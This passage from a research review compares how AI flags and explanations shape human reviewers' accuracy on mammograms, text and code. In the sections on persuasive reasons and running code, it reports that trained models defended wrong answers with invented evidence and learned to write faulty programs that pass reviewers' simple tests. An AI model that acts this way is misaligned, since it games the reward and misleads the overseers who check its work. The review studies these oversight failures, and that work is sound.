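| Krishna and colleagues: news summaries | 4 selected participants | 3 minutes | Marks on suspected errors, links to evidence | Marked 55% of wrong words in a separate test | +17 | |
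| Nguyen and colleagues: answers to questions | 63 students | 2 minutes | Highlights on supporting facts | Half of the answers right | −17 | +6 |
| Jain and colleagues: factual sentences | About 72 raters per group | | Explanation and verdict | Right on 60.5% | | |
| Haduong and Smith: hotel reviews | 302 online participants | Bonus only within 30 seconds, or no limit | Verdict, with or without reasons | Right on 50% | | |
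| Tufano and colleagues: small programs | 29 developers | | ChatGPT's review | Listed 42% of planted problems | 0 | |
| McAleese and colleagues: programs | Paid contractors | | AI critic's comments | | | |
| Dissanayake and colleagues: short functions | 36 programmers | | Test results | Exposed half of the faulty functions | | |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: records of an agent's actions | 12 employees | 5 minutes (soft limit) | Checklist | Half of the answers right | 0 | +8 |

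Only six of the 14 studies report both changes, and none of those six tested program code. There is therefore almost no evidence that flags raise or lower specificity more for code than for images.

Changes in sensitivity vary as much within one type of material as between types. The two largest changes for text are in opposite directions, one with marks on suspected errors and the other with marks on supporting facts. For images, the changes range from −32 points, on cases chosen because the AI had failed on them, to +16 points, for qualified radiographers.

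### A word, a bug and a case are different units

Sensitivity also depends on what the researchers count. Krishna and colleagues counted erroneous words, Tufano and colleagues counted problems in a program, and the mammography studies counted women or examinations. A ten-point change in sensitivity therefore means something different in each case.

The programs that Tufano and colleagues used contained four planted problems on average. If a reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each of four problems, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one is 94%. Sensitivity would therefore be 50% in a study that counted individual problems, but 94% in a study that counted faulty programs in which the reviewer found at least one problem. If a flag raised the chance for each problem to 60%, sensitivity would rise by ten percentage points in the study that counted problems and by less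 than four in the study that counted programs.

Specificity also depends on the unit. A reviewer who passes 99.5% of the correct words in a text has a specificity of 99.5% for words but only 61% for summaries of 100 words, again assuming independence, because the reviewer has a 39% chance of wrongly marking at least one word in a sound summary of that length.

Whether to score reviewers on whole items or on individual errors depends on how their reviews will be used. If one error is enough to send a summary back, the useful measure is whether they judged the summary correctly. If every bug has to be fixed before a program can run, the useful measure is how many of the bugs they found.

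### First impressions of images

A real difference might arise because trained readers can form an impression of a whole image in a fraction of a second, but have to read text and code in sequence. A hurried radiologist might still notice something wrong in an unmarked part of a mammogram, while a programmer who skips an unflagged function learns nothing about it. If so, when time is short, a tool's failure to flag a problem should harm reviews of text and code more than reviews of images.

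This problem was severe in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. The passages averaged roughly 3,700 words (about 5,000 language-model tokens). Reading one at 250 words a minute would take about 15 minutes, but reviewers had three. They must have skimmed or skipped most of each passage, so they had to rely on the model to point to the relevant part.

A first impression of an image gives reviewers only limited protection against the AI's mistakes. The mammogram readers could see the whole image and still missed many more of the cancers that the AI hadn't marked. In the face-matching experiment, people who saw the faces only briefly did little better than guessing, so most of the useful information came from looking longer.

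In the luggage experiments, time pressure did harm both when people saw the whole X-ray with advice shown first and when they had to uncover it piece by piece, which removed the first impression. This suggests that the first impression did not determine the result, although the experiments also differed in other ways. It remains a conjecture that first impressions protect readers of images against missing flags.

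### The cost of checking

The time and effort needed to check whether a flag, or its absence, is right can differ between images, text and code. A radiologist can often check a mark by looking at one place in the image, but a fact-checker may have to search for a source, and a programmer may have to write a test.

A short text can take much longer to check than a complicated image. Across the experiments by Jain and colleagues, raters spent an average of 2.4 to 4.6 minutes on each sentence. British readers spent a median of 25 to 34 seconds on a mammogram, depending on the number of marks. The comparison is crude because the mammogram readers were specialists and the raters were not.

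Suppose a reviewer has an hour to check 40 flags, or 90 seconds each. That is plenty for most marks on an X-ray. But if the flags are on factual sentences that take 2.4 minutes each to check, the reviewer can check only 25 and must accept or dismiss the other 15 unchecked. So a time limit that hardly affects how people handle flags on images could make people checking text rely heavily on the flags.

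This suggests that false flags should do less harm where people can easily check them, and the rise in specificity on falsely marked mammograms is consistent with that. The wrong BI-RADS categories fit this prediction less well, because they misled radiologists even though the whole mammogram was on the screen. Whether a flag points to something decisive may matter more than whether it appears on an image.

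Checking for missing flags takes a lot of work in images, text and code alike. Confirming that an unmarked mammogram is healthy means searching all of it, and confirming that an unmarked text is accurate means verifying every claim. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that participants missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert and acted on alerts that were wrong. Correct alerts greatly reduced errors. Task complexity made no difference, although the researchers had expected it to. The effort of checking may still matter, because a complex task can include an easy check, and a simple one can require information that is hard to find.

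Making checking easier may help, but the evidence is limited. When Jain and colleagues let the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and gave people the rest, accuracy over the full set was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Giving people search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. Part of this gain may come from practice, because many of the raters who got quotations had taken part before, and in a later round more experienced raters reached 90.3% without help.

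The quotations did not clearly save time either. Raters who had them took about four minutes per sentence, compared with 2.4 minutes for the first unaided group, but the raters with quotations also had harder sentences. Nobody has tested whether quotations help when a deadline leaves no time to read them.

### Reasons that persuade

Flags on text and code often come with a written reason, while many image systems show only an outline and a score. A reason can help the reviewer check a flag, but it can also make a false flag convincing.

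*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested written explanations and text highlights on the same material. Tutors and online participants made tutoring decisions with an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the AI explained its reasons in writing, people were more likely to make a wrong decision after a wrong suggestion (p = 0.004). Highlights had no detectable effect (p = 0.48), though a small one remains possible. The result for written explanations resembles the results for factual sentences, where people over-relied on the AI's verdict when it came with an explanation. These findings suggest that a text flag without a reason might affect people more like a mark on an image than like a written argument.

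Training can also make bad reasons more persuasive. After training, the text models tested by Wen and colleagues defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and with arguments that were consistent but false. Some reviewers became confident that these answers were right. These arguments were part of the work under review, but an AI that explains its flags could learn to argue this way if people reward explanations that convince them.

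Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 participants to judge used-car prices with AI advice based on both photographs and written specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. Seeing the two conclusions agree made people follow the overall advice more, whether it was right or wrong, even though the agreement came with no argument. Seeing them disagree did not change what people did.

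The AI was right 75% of the time in both situations, so agreement was not evidence of its accuracy. Outside the experiment, agreement between two sources usually is some evidence that they are right, so participants may have applied a sensible rule where it didn't work. The experiment mixed photographs and specifications but did not test whether people trust advice based on photographs more.

As with the highlighted answers, if the AI is usually right, persuasion can raise reviewers' average accuracy even while making them worse at catching the AI's errors. This may be why explanations were linked to larger average gains in *AutoAnalysis*, even though written reasons increased over-reliance in the tutoring experiment.

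### Running the code

Reviewers can easily dismiss a false flag about a specific failure, such as a crash on an empty file, by running the code. Running it helps much less when the flag is about code being hard to maintain, or about a bug that appears only when many people use the program at once.

Running code helps less when the tool has failed to flag a bug, because the reviewer has to think of an input that would expose it. In a pilot for the experiment by Wen and colleagues, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed all the tests supplied with its problem, which averaged 34.

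Reviewers' verdicts correlated at 0.59 with whether the program passed the two simplest of these tests, but at only 0.49 with whether it passed all of them, so reviewers were better at recognising programs that passed easy tests than programs that were correct. The researchers then rewarded the model for passing those two simple tests, which may explain why it learned to write faulty programs that also passed the reviewers' tests. The programs also became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

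Reviewers' sensitivity fell by 18 points even though they could run the program. In the earlier experiment with coding agents, reviewers could also run the program but still missed most of the silent defects. Neither experiment had a group who could only read the code, so reviewers might have done even worse without the option to run it.

### What looks the same in all three

People seem to concentrate on what the machine has marked, whether they are reviewing images, text or code. Eye tracking showed this for mammograms, and the overlap between reviewers' comments suggests it for code. For text, the only evidence is that students accepted some answers whose highlights left out a relevant fact.

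People also miss faults that the machine didn't flag. The evidence is strongest for mammograms, where the same readers judged the cancers the AI had missed both with and without its help. For code, the evidence is a rough estimate from the ChatGPT reviews. Text might be an exception. In a small experiment, people with GenAudit may have found unmarked errors almost as often as before, but this is weak evidence.

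### Expertise, machine accuracy and study design

Most of the image studies tested medical professionals, while many of the text studies tested online workers. In the tutoring experiment, when the AI showed only a wrong label, online participants made the wrong decision in about 76% of cases, compared with 66% for tutors. *AutoAnalysis* also found that online workers gained less from AI than other participants did. But expertise is unlikely to explain the whole gap between images and text, because in the 2024 meta-analysis experts and non-experts gained almost the same amount over working alone (0.67 and 0.63).

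The AI's accuracy relative to the reviewer's is a more likely explanation. Teams beat both the person and the AI by an average of 0.46 when the person was the more accurate of the two, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This could explain the difference between birds and hotel reviews even if images have no special effect.

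Study design could also explain part of the gap. The gain was 0.74 in experiments that tested the same people with and without AI, and 0.52 in those that compared separate groups. Imaging researchers often have the same readers judge the same cases twice, as in the studies of British mammograms and of liver cancers. The main experiments on highlighted answers and factual sentences used separate groups. If the experiments in the meta-analysis follow the same pattern, image studies would show larger gains even if AI helped equally with both kinds of material.

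If every image study had used an AI stronger than its participants and tested the same people twice, and no text study had done either, the differences for relative ability (0.34) and design (0.22) would add up to 0.56, more than the 0.43 difference between images and text. The real studies are surely more mixed, so the material may have some effect of its own.
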